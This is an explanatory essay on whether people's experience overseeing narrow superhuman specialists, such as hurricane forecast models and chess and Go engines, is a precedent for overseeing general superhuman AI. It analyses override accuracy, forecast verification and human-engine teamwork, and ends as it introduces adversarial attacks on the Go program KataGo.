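# Deference to Narrow Superhuman Specialists as a Precedent for Overseeing General Superhuman AI

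## Why trusted superhuman specialists are offered as a precedent

A narrow superhuman specialist is a machine that outperforms the best human experts at one well-defined task and does nothing else. Chess engines and pocket calculators are examples. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that "computer" was once a job title, and that NASA still used human computers into the 1960s. A ten-dollar calculator now outperforms all of them, and people use it without worry. Weather forecasters likewise rely on models whose calculations they could never do themselves, and courts hear statistics about DNA samples that no analyst could work out by hand.

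Several companies are trying to build general superhuman AI, which would outperform human experts across most intellectual tasks, including the tasks that people would use to check it. If people already defer every day to machines they cannot match, overseeing such an AI may be a familiar problem on a larger scale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, repeats a worry from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something tautological in asking humans to monitor systems whose purpose is to improve on human performance. Hospitals and weather services still keep people in that role. Whether those people do anything useful varies by field, and the value of the precedent depends on whether they do.

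### The terms

Deference means acting on a system's output without being able to confirm it oneself, as a mayor does when she evacuates a town because a model forecasts a hurricane. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that deference should be the default, but that users should withhold it in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange thinks the track-record argument for deference goes too far. It holds that if a source reliably outperforms you, your best route to the truth is to replace your own reasons with its judgment, because mixing your reasons back in risks lowering your accuracy. Deference is blind when it continues even though evidence for the system's reliability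 is absent or points the other way. The mayor would be deferring blindly if the model had missed the last three storms and she still evacuated the town because of its forecast.

In an override, a person replaces the system's output with their own judgement, as when a forecaster shifts the predicted landfall fifty miles north. The value added is how much such changes improve accuracy, and it can be negative.

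Measuring it requires ground truth, the actual outcome or correct answer used to score an output. For the hurricane, this is where the storm comes ashore. Other fields often rely on expert opinion instead, and Manheim shows in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* how badly that can go. Suppose an AI detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. If the radiologists' reading is the answer key, the correct detection is scored as an error, and nobody finds out unless someone checks which patients have a visible tumour a year later. Expert opinion is a tolerable substitute for ground truth while the experts are better than the machine, but once the machine surpasses them, it starts to lose marks for correct answers that they missed.

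Verification here means any procedure that gives evidence, even if inconclusive, on whether an output or the system producing it is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but may still be able to say that it is not a heart disease. Engineers use the word more narrowly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, and validating it means checking that the specification describes the right thing.

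A track record is a set of scored past outputs used as evidence about future ones. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Such a forecaster is still wrong fairly often, but readers can tell from the percentages how likely each forecast is to be wrong.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise AI more capable than themselves. In one such method, debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who could not have answered it alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with the overseer's shortage of time, and with making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough in training.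 Bowman and colleagues (2022) were concerned with the overseer's shortage of ability, since systems may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Narrow specialists may offer some guidance on the shortage of ability. A good part of the precedent's appeal is that people have lived with superhuman specialists for decades, whereas the same paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

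### Trusting an output and trusting a system

When a program reports that a large number is the product of two primes, anyone can multiply the factors to check that they give the number, without trusting the program. Barak and Edelman say people can likewise judge software, bridge designs and scientific papers on their own merits. They contrast these with a queen sacrifice in chess that is sound only because every possible reply has a counter-move, and so on down an enormous tree. A player who cannot search the tree has to take the move on trust.

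The player can have evidence about the engine. Manheim notes that for decades, one could have measured a chess program by asking grandmasters to grade its moves. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Engines now play one another and are ranked by the results. So people know that the best engines are stronger than any human, even though they often cannot say why a particular move is good.

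Yin and colleagues show with some simple algebra how far apart the two kinds of trust can be. Take multiple-choice questions with K options, and suppose that for each question a specialist can only rule out one wrong option, picked at random from the wrong ones. Let q be the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option. Its accuracy is then, on average,

(K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With four options and q at 95%, the estimated accuracy is 85%. A wrong answer lands on the ruled-out option one time in three, so if 5% of answers land there, about 15% must be wrong. This lets the specialists estimate the system's accuracy without confirming any of its answers.

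A system's track record supports trust in its next output only if the next case resembles the past ones. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with Raven's Progressive Matrices, pattern puzzles that predict a broad reasoning ability in people. In the 1990s, computer models that programmers had heavily hand-tailored were beating most people at these puzzles, and it is easy to imagine a program that solves every one and fails at everything else. This is not much of a problem for a narrow specialist such as a chess engine, because it is competent at one task and people use it only for that task.

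### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose that an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time and a model 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a question which fools the model is no likelier than any other to fool the expert. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The expert is right and the model wrong in 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25% of all cases. The model is right and the expert wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25%. The expert is therefore correct in this share of the disagreements:

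0.85 × 0.05 / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.23

When an expert with an excellent record by human standards disagrees with this model, she is wrong more than three times in four. If she overrides it every time they disagree, accuracy drops to her own 85%, the same as it would be without the model.

Overriding the model improves accuracy only if the expert can pick out disagreements in which she is more likely to be right than the model. Over 10,000 questions the two disagree 1,850 times, and she is right in 425 of these and the model in 1,425. Suppose she notices a cue, such as a fact about the patient that never reached the model, that appears in 40% of the disagreements where she is right and 8% of those where the model is right. That makes 170 cases against 114, so overriding only when the cue appears gains 56 correct answers and raises accuracy from 95% to 95.56%. The gain is modest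 even though the cue is rather good, being five times as common where she is right as where the model is. A cue less than about 3.4 times as common would have lowered accuracy. An expert who could spot every model error that she did not share would reach 99.25%, so there is room for larger gains.

Assuming independence may also be too generous. Experts and models often learn from the same examples, and then they tend to make correlated errors (mistakes on the same cases). If both are wrong together in 3% of cases, rather than the 0.75% expected under independence, the share of disagreements in which the expert is right falls to 14%, and answers they agree on are right 96.5% of the time instead of 99%. Even if the two were never wrong together, which is the best case for an expert who always overrides the model, she would be right in only a quarter of the disagreements.

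*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges in a large American city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip. On average, overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points. Because misconduct can't be observed for defendants who are kept in jail, the study used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look like poor predictors just because they released more people. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they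 used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Evidence from a child-maltreatment hotline is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a risk tool when the score it displayed was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. People can evidently sense some bad outputs. But this sense, like the cue above, helps only if it is strong enough to make up for the gap in accuracy between the person and the model, so the same cue stops helping as the model improves. Chess is the extreme case, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a human paired with a chess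 engine can hardly do better than defer to it. Something similar can happen with language models. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people questioning a model that was right 75% of the time ended up right 71% of the time.

### The argument from precedent

With these terms in hand, one can state the argument from precedent as follows.

1. People already oversee specialists that outperform them.
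2. The methods they use to do so work.
3. General superhuman AI is relevantly similar to those specialists.
4. Therefore, the same methods will work for overseeing general superhuman AI.

Whether premise 1 is true depends largely on what "oversee" means. If it means correcting individual outputs, the premise is false of chess, where hardly anyone can improve on the engine's moves. The premise is more plausible if "oversee" is read more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of control within a larger system of risk management. Narayanan and Kapoor trust periodic audits and live monitoring more than a human who approves every decision, since that human tends to start approving without scrutiny. In this broader sense, a weather service that scores its models every season is overseeing them, whether or not forecasters correct individual forecasts.

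The claim that the methods work is also easy to accept too quickly. Things may have gone well because the machine was good, even though the overseer did nothing. A hundred correct scans can't show that oversight works if nobody checked them. To support the conclusion, the methods must have made the reliance safe, by catching errors or by showing in advance where the machine would fail. Cases in which people kept trusting a machine despite evidence that it was unreliable count against premise 2, or at least require its defenders to specify the conditions under which the methods work.

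Those conditions determine what "relevantly similar" means in premise 3, the premise writers on AI mostly disagree about. If oversight of chess engines works because games end and someone counts the wins, then the comparison depends on whether a general AI's work also ends in something people can count. It matters very little that both run on neural networks. The definitions alone strain the comparison in one way, because general superhuman AI would be better than people at the checking as well, whereas a calculator has no part in checking calculators.

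AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) offers another precedent in organisations, which routinely outperform the individuals who try to control them. Organisations are closer to general AI in breadth than specialist machines are, since a government or a large company can do many things well. But they consist of people, who can resign, leak and testify, and anyone trying to oversee an organisation relies on this constantly.

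The specialists at least allow a fairly direct test of premise 2, and the evidence comes from five of them: weather models, chess and Go engines, AI that reads medical scans, software that interprets DNA mixtures, and models that price financial risk. A single success would show only that oversight can work somewhere, but comparing these five may reveal what the successes depended on, because they differ in how long it takes to learn whether the system was right. It takes days for a hurricane, years for a mortgage bond, and perhaps never happens for a stain at a crime scene. The five also differ in how superhuman they are. Chess engines are indisputably superhuman. DNA software is better described as doing what analysts could not do by hand, so there is no human score to compare it with. Financial models are the weakest example, since they value more securities, faster, than any analyst could,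 but not necessarily more accurately. They are included because people deferred to them as if they were more accurate.

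## Weather forecasting: human corrections to model forecasts

When a tropical storm is active in the Atlantic or the eastern North Pacific, the US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. A human forecaster writes it after looking at the output of a dozen or more computer models. Within five days, anyone can compare the forecast and the model outputs with what the storm did, and work out whether the forecaster was more or less accurate than the models.

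### How forecasts are scored

After each season the Center compares its forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of where every storm went and how strong it was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules and the results for 2025. Forecasters cannot revise their record afterwards. If a storm does something unexpected and the Center rushes out a special advisory, the original forecast still counts. The best track involves some judgement because staff smooth it by hand, and it can differ by 5 or 10 miles from the eye's actual position at a given hour. That difference is small next to the typical error in a three-day forecast, and the staff work from observations of the storm, whereas the only standard in Manheim's example was the radiologists' own reading.

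The error of a track forecast is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. On its own it is a poor guide to how good the forecaster is, because some storms are much easier to forecast than others. So the Center also runs a deliberately ignorant model called CLIPER5, which extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms, and which has no information about the state of the atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on that baseline:

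skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

For two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the average error was 190.6 nautical miles for the baseline and 53.4 for the official forecast, which gives the official forecast a skill of 72%. Skill is zero when a forecast only matches the baseline and negative when it is worse.

The baseline is most useful in odd years. In 2025 the official five-day forecasts of wind speed in the Atlantic were off by 20.4 knots on average, against 13.6 over the previous five years. That looks like a sharp decline. But the error of the no-skill model for wind speed rose even more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so skill went up from about 32% to 46%. The season had three Category 5 hurricanes, and its storms were simply harder to forecast. (The Center also has a federal performance target for wind speed, set in raw error, and it missed that target by a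 wide margin in the same year.)

The Center also uses past errors to show the public how far to trust the next forecast. The cone on its maps consists of circles around the forecast positions, each large enough to hold two-thirds of the official errors from the previous five years. In 2026 the circle for an Atlantic storm three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles. Forecasters' probabilities are also checked against what happened. Their estimates of the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days are generally well calibrated, but their seven-day estimates tend to be too low.

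The formula can also measure what a forecaster adds to a model, with the model's error replacing the baseline's. If the model missed by 50 miles and the forecaster missed by 45, her value added is 10%. If she missed by 55, it is −10%. The comparison is fair only if both forecast the same storms at the same times, and Cangialosi and colleagues compare models with forecasters only when they did.

### A shrinking margin over the models

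Forecasters have been correcting automated guidance since at least the 1970s. An early form of this guidance, model output statistics (MOS), uses equations fitted to past forecasts and observations to convert the output of a physics-based model into a local forecast, such as tomorrow's high at a particular airport. MOS worked well enough that in 1977 Leonard Snellman, a meteorologist at the National Weather Service, warned of a "meteorological cancer", by which he meant forecasters passing the guidance along and no longer practising meteorology.

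By 1993, forecasters had little left to correct in ordinary temperature forecasts. Harold Brooks's *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* notes that model output statistics (MOS) forecasts of the next day's highs and lows in the United States were within 5°F of the actual temperature 85% of the time, and within 10°F more than 98% of the time. Brooks estimated that a forecaster had the chance to make a big difference to perhaps 14 of the 730 highs and lows in a year. Given these scores, he thought there was a significant probability that humans would be out of the forecasting loop within 20 years, except for presenting the results. More than 20 years later, they are still in the loop.

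*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) measured how much forecasters at a national centre in Maryland were still improving on model forecasts. For heavy rain it used the threat score, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The score gives no credit for correctly predicting that there will be no heavy rain, which is the usual outcome.

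For an inch or more of rain on the first day, the forecasters scored 20–40% better than the two main American models over two decades. They scored 5–15% better than the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Novak and colleagues also compared them with an automated blend of several models that corrected for the models' recurring errors. In 2012 there was no statistically significant difference between the forecasters and the blend, which was ready an hour earlier. The forecasters did worse on temperature, where a corrected average of the European Centre's ensemble (many runs of one model from slightly different starting points) beat them significantly at five to seven days ahead.

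The same forecasters' corrections added a great deal or nothing, depending on which model forecast they were compared with. Novak and colleagues thought it premature to claim that forecasters were superior until they could beat the best available guidance, and asked whether the period of human superiority had ended.

Part of the forecasters' lead over the American models may also have come from issuing their forecasts later. Their overnight rain forecast went out five hours after one of those models and seven hours after the other, which allowed time for new observations. For temperature, Novak and colleagues found that the forecasters' preliminary version still beat a MOS forecast issued four hours later, by 4–5%, so fresher information can't have been the whole explanation.

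The human margin on temperature forecasts shrank over thirty years, though not steadily. It shrank partly because the Center switched in 1998 to comparing its forecasters with a better form of statistical guidance. From about 2005 the margin grew again, to around 5%, after forecasters began choosing how much weight to give each model and then editing the result. Their lead over the European Centre's rain forecasts also nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012, perhaps because they were learning where that model went wrong. Forecasters can get better at correcting a model, but most of the improvement in the official rain forecasts came from the models themselves. The forecasters' yearly scores closely tracked those of the American models, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88.

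### Two forecasters with perfect knowledge

All these comparisons use averages, and Brooks gives an example of how averages can mislead. Two hypothetical forecasters receive the 1993 MOS temperatures. Forecaster A knows which of them will be exactly right, leaves those alone, and moves all the others by 1°F in the right direction. Forecaster B knows which forecasts will be off by more than 10°F, changes those to the exact temperature, and leaves the rest alone.

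Forecaster A reduces the root-mean-square error by 17.4%, and forecaster B reduces it by only 11.1%. But A's corrections have no practical use, because nobody changes their plans when the forecast high is 71 instead of 70. B removes every forecast that would have left people badly unprepared. He scores worse because he intervenes on fewer than 2% of days, while A makes a tiny improvement nearly every day. B's 11.1% reduction means that those few days held about a fifth of the year's total squared error. He would do even worse on a plain average of the errors, which doesn't give large errors the extra weight that squaring does.

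Novak and colleagues, following standard usage in meteorology, separate the quality of a forecast (how well it matches what happened) from its value (how much it helps the people who act on it). Value added, as defined in the previous section, measures quality. Brooks's example shows that a forecaster can score well on it and be useless, or score modestly and be worth a salary. It does not show that real forecasters resemble B, because both of his forecasters are clairvoyant, and real ones have trouble knowing in advance which days the model will fail. Brooks also points out that models do best in simple weather, so the days on which they fail tend to be the hardest for everybody, and the forecaster then has no good guidance to start from.

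His remedy was to score forecasters first on whether they can tell on which days they could improve the forecast, and then on how well they do when they try. Data from Novak and colleagues bear on the first question and suggest that forecasters at least didn't make their largest changes at random. When they moved a MOS temperature by only a degree or two, they improved it by about 5%. When they moved it by 8°F or more, which they rarely did, they usually moved it in the right direction and improved it by close to 15%.

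For extreme rain, three inches or more in a day, the results were more mixed. One day ahead, forecasters beat the European Centre's model in both of the years tested but only tied with the corrected blend. Three days ahead, they had no significant advantage over any of the serious competitors. These results don't fit very well with the idea that human forecasters are most useful when the stakes are high.

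### The 2025 hurricane season

The Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. The most important came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Traditional models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. DeepMind's model learned from thousands of past storms, and meteorologists often cannot say why it makes a particular forecast. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that this made him and his colleagues a little uncomfortable. But the Center can score such a model exactly as it scores any other. These were the average errors of the official forecast and of DeepMind's ensemble average, with track errors in nautical miles and wind errors in knots:

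| | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic track, DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific track, DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind, official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
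| Atlantic wind, DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had a smaller track error than the official forecast out to four days, and the official forecast was a little better at five. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about level for a day and a half, and then the model pulled ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model's lead in the Atlantic as slight, but at three days its error there was 18% smaller than the official forecast's (a skill of 77% against 72%).

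The comparison covers only guidance that arrived in time for forecasters to use. They had DeepMind's track forecast along with everyone else's, but their own forecasts were less accurate than DeepMind's on average. If they had copied DeepMind's every time, their four-day forecasts for the eastern Pacific would have missed by an average of 57 miles instead of 78. Measured against DeepMind's error instead of the baseline's, their value added there was −37%.

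Calling this a failure of judgement would be unfair, because in June 2025 the model had no record in live use and new models normally take years to refine. A forecaster who deferred to it completely from the first day would have done well mostly by luck. The sample is also small. The four-day comparison for the eastern Pacific uses 66 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, and leaves out the season's first five storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

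Forecasters did better on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific the official forecast beat DeepMind's at every interval, and in the Atlantic the two were roughly even. The Center's staff also seem to be good at anticipating rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within a day. This is among the most dangerous things a hurricane can do near a coast, and among the hardest to forecast. Over 2023–25 the official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models did in both basins. They also had a better threat score, so they did not catch more simply by predicting rapid intensification more often. But DeepMind's model was not in use for most of those three years, so the result mainly shows that forecasters beat older models, and is weak evidence that humans can still do something AI can't.

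The same goes for consistency. If the forecast landfall swings between Louisiana and Florida every six hours, officials can't plan an evacuation around it, even if each forecast is good given the evidence at the time. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts four and five days ahead changed less from one issue to the next than those of the models they examined, which did not include DeepMind's.

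### The 2026 season

Forecasters had a year's evidence about DeepMind's model by the start of the 2026 season, and they used it, but the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than theirs. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures for storms up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. DeepMind's track errors were smaller than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. On wind speed, the model was level with the official forecast, and both were less accurate than an automated consensus that weights several models and corrects their biases as the season goes on.

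Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore at Destin, Florida, on 9 October, was the most public test. Physics-based models favoured a landfall further west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models favoured Alabama or the Florida panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the weather company HurriLab, which found that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The main physics-based ensembles were too far west and a day or more late. Franklin's running totals, updated for the same article, still showed that DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones in both oceans. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the official forecast had predicted Isaias's strength more accurately than DeepMind's.

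These figures are preliminary. The Center published its verification of 2025 at the end of March 2026, and the final one for 2026 can't be done until the best tracks are finished. The Atlantic half will provide little evidence, because the Atlantic had ten named storms and only Isaias became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The Pacific half will provide more, since Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, reports 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

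A good score for one AI model, or for one kind of forecast, does not show that another will be accurate. In 2025 the European Centre's AI model forecast tracks about as well as DeepMind's. At forecasting wind speed, Lowry writes, it was worse than a simple climatology, because it vastly underestimated how strong storms would become. The fault was obvious from the scores, and in August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in its developers' tests on the 2025 storms. The correction does not yet apply to the ensemble version, which professional forecasters rely on. A forecaster who knows about the fault can use the model's track forecasts and ignore its forecasts of storm strength.

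### Records outside the training data

Hurricanes are rare at any given place, but models have thousands of them to learn from. Weather that is entirely absent from the training data might be more worrying. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in April 2026) tests how AI models cope with such weather.

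Zhang and colleagues found the most extreme value for each place and calendar month in the 1979 to 2017 data used to train the AI models. Any later value beyond that extreme counted as a record. If the hottest July reading for a place in Siberia was 31°C, then 33°C in July 2020 would qualify. Physics World gives the totals for 2020 as 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points, so there were fewer separate events than records. Zhang and colleagues then compared forecasts from three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and from operational versions of the first two, with those of the European Centre's physics-based model.

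AI models had overtaken the physics-based model on ordinary benchmarks, but they did worse than it on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. They forecast records too rarely, and the records they did forecast were too mild. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* adds that the gap was widest at short lead times, when people make their final preparations. The underestimates also grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as one would expect from models that have learned what usually happens and have no equations to rely on.

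The test picks its cases by their outcome, so a model that predicted a record every day would look very good on the days when records fell. This selection can't explain the whole result, because the AI models also forecast too few records overall.

A more serious limit is that all the models date from 2023 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues did not test DeepMind's hurricane model or the AI ensembles that the European Centre and the US weather service launched in 2025. These newer systems may well have the same weakness, since they also learn from past weather, but its size may differ.

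The study provides something like the cue in the previous section's arithmetic, a condition that forecasters can sometimes recognise before deciding whether to defer. If the physics-based model forecasts a record temperature and the AI model stops just short of the record, forecasters have a reason to believe the physics-based model, at least with AI models of the kind tested. This does not make physics-based models the safer choice in all dangerous weather, since the physics-based forecast for Isaias pointed to the wrong coast.

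### Knowing when to override

The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) of 8 October shows how forecasters dealt with that split. The physics-based models put the track further west and the AI models put it further east. The forecasters kept their track close to DeepMind's average and the corrected consensus because, they said, these had performed best that year. They discussed the meteorology at length, including the weather systems steering the storm, but did not claim that it showed which group of models was right.

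Forecasters treated smaller storms similarly. In August 2026 the National Hurricane Center shifted its track for Tropical Storm Iselle towards the equator, putting it closest to DeepMind's average. In another Iselle advisory, it barely changed the track, which was again near DeepMind's and the consensus. In these cases, forecasters appear to have been choosing among several models' forecasts more than correcting a single model.

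Forecasters mostly add steadiness and interpretation to the model forecasts. Brennan told Meszaros that they provide continuity from one update to the next and turn a forecast of the storm into a forecast of its hazards, which is what people on the coast need. Steadiness can make forecasts less accurate. When Hurricane Lowell sideswiped the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than the official ones, but its early forecasts jumped about far more. Lowry says that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid such jumps, so not all of the official forecast's extra error should be attributed to bad judgement. That does not show that the trade-off is worthwhile. A program could also damp the jumps by averaging each run with the one before. A person is needed for this only if she can tell a real change in the storm's path from a passing wobble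 better than a formula can, and the published scores do not settle whether forecasters can.

The best evidence that forecasters know when to correct a model is still the set of large temperature corrections that Novak and colleagues examined. But the forecasters were departing from guidance derived from one American model, and they could see the European Centre's forecasts while they did so. In some of those cases, they may have been switching to a better model rather than relying on their own judgment about the weather. That is a useful skill, but it only helps when a better model is available.

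The test that Brooks proposed would be easy to run for hurricanes. The official tracks and DeepMind's are both on file, so one could take the cases in which forecasters departed furthest from the model and count how often the departure helped. The annual averages don't show this, because they also include the cases in which forecasters more or less agreed with the model. The averages for the eastern Pacific suggest that large departures might help on wind speed and hurt on track. If the test confirmed this, forecasters would know which of their disagreements with the model to trust.

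## Chess and Go engines

The owner of a chess engine can test it by having it play a thousand games overnight, while weather forecasters wait days to learn whether a model was right. The rules are fixed, every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and anyone can replay the moves.

Game results also settle disputes between engines and experts. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game looked absurd. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver, who says Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake, because they learn from childhood to play this kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board and AlphaGo had played it on the fifth. AlphaGo won the game and the match, and Silver says the move is now part of Go knowledge.

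A player who doubts an engine's move can let the engine search further ahead or check the move with a rival engine. Both tests are easy to run, but neither is fully independent of the engine. A longer search still uses the same network or formula to evaluate the positions it reaches, and rival engines that learned in much the same way may make correlated errors.

### Endgame tablebases

For some chess positions, the result of best play is known exactly. An endgame tablebase lists it for every position with a given set of pieces. A program builds the table backwards from checkmates, which it marks as lost for the checkmated side. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a lost position, and as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a won position. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. The entries don't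 depend on judgement, and anyone can check one against the positions one move away.

Complete tables exist for the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A game starts with 32 pieces, and each extra piece multiplies the storage needed by roughly a hundred, so the tables cover only the last stage of a game.

Early endgame tables exposed errors in grandmasters' play and teaching. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, to win with a queen against a rook, with a table choosing the defender's moves. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win. Browne failed to win within the fifty moves that the rules allow, studied the ending, and won on his second attempt, on the fiftieth move. In 1983 Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight showed that the bishops win, though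 it can take 66 moves, even from a set-up that had been believed for more than a century to let the knight hold a draw.

Engines also mistake some drawn positions for wins. A king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board cannot beat a lone king if the bishop cannot control the corner where the pawn would become a queen and the defending king gets there first. An engine that mostly counts pieces will score this position as winning. Programmers have since dealt with this case, but engines can still misjudge fortresses, positions in which the weaker side sits behind a barrier that the opponent cannot break. The engine reports a large advantage but moves its pieces around without making progress. Many engines now look up endgame tables during a search, which removes such errors once few enough pieces are left.

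An endgame table can be correct for a slightly different game from the one people play. The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a table that ignores this rule lists some draws as wins. Newer tables take the rule into account.

### Human and engine together

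Pairing a strong player with an engine made sense while engines still made errors that the player could see. In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which both players consult an engine during the game. He drew his match against Veselin Topalov 3–3, a month after beating him 4–0 in rapid games without engines. Having the same help seems to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage, although six games are very little evidence.

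In freestyle chess, teams could combine any number of people and engines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the 2005 tournament, in a field that included grandmasters with engines. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the machines could make up for weaker chess skill. He also wrote that human-machine teams in that event dominated even the strongest computers playing alone.

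That second observation matters more for oversight. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, distinguish two gains that are easy to confuse. If P is performance, H the human and A the AI, then

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}.

A beginner who copies every move from Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, plays far better than they would alone (augmentation) but no better than Stockfish would alone, so there is no synergy. When the machine is the stronger partner, synergy is what the human adds to its performance. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments with people and AI in many fields. It found that AI help improved human performance on average, but the combination did no better than the stronger partner alone.

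Engines have improved so much since 2005 that a person who overrides one now will usually make its moves worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi think people now contribute in other ways. Work they cite on conventional, human-plus-engine and engine-only tournaments found that chess ability predicted results less well once strong engines were used, while skill at choosing and tuning the engines began to matter.

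If humans still add something to engine play, it should show up in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation permits engines. The great majority of games in recent world championship finals were draws, but this does not prove that the players contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so if everyone is already playing close to perfectly, better play would rarely change the result.

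Frequent draws also make the winners hard to interpret. Suppose that each player has 16 games, that 90% of games are draws, and that either player is equally likely to win the rest. About one player in ten will finish with at least two more wins than losses by luck alone, so a field of 17 should produce one or two of them. A title won by that margin is weak evidence that the champion's judgement helped. The finals also have no official entry for an engine playing by itself, which would be needed to test for synergy. The 2005 result is reasonable evidence that people could once improve on engines, but today's correspondence results cannot show that they still do.

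### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

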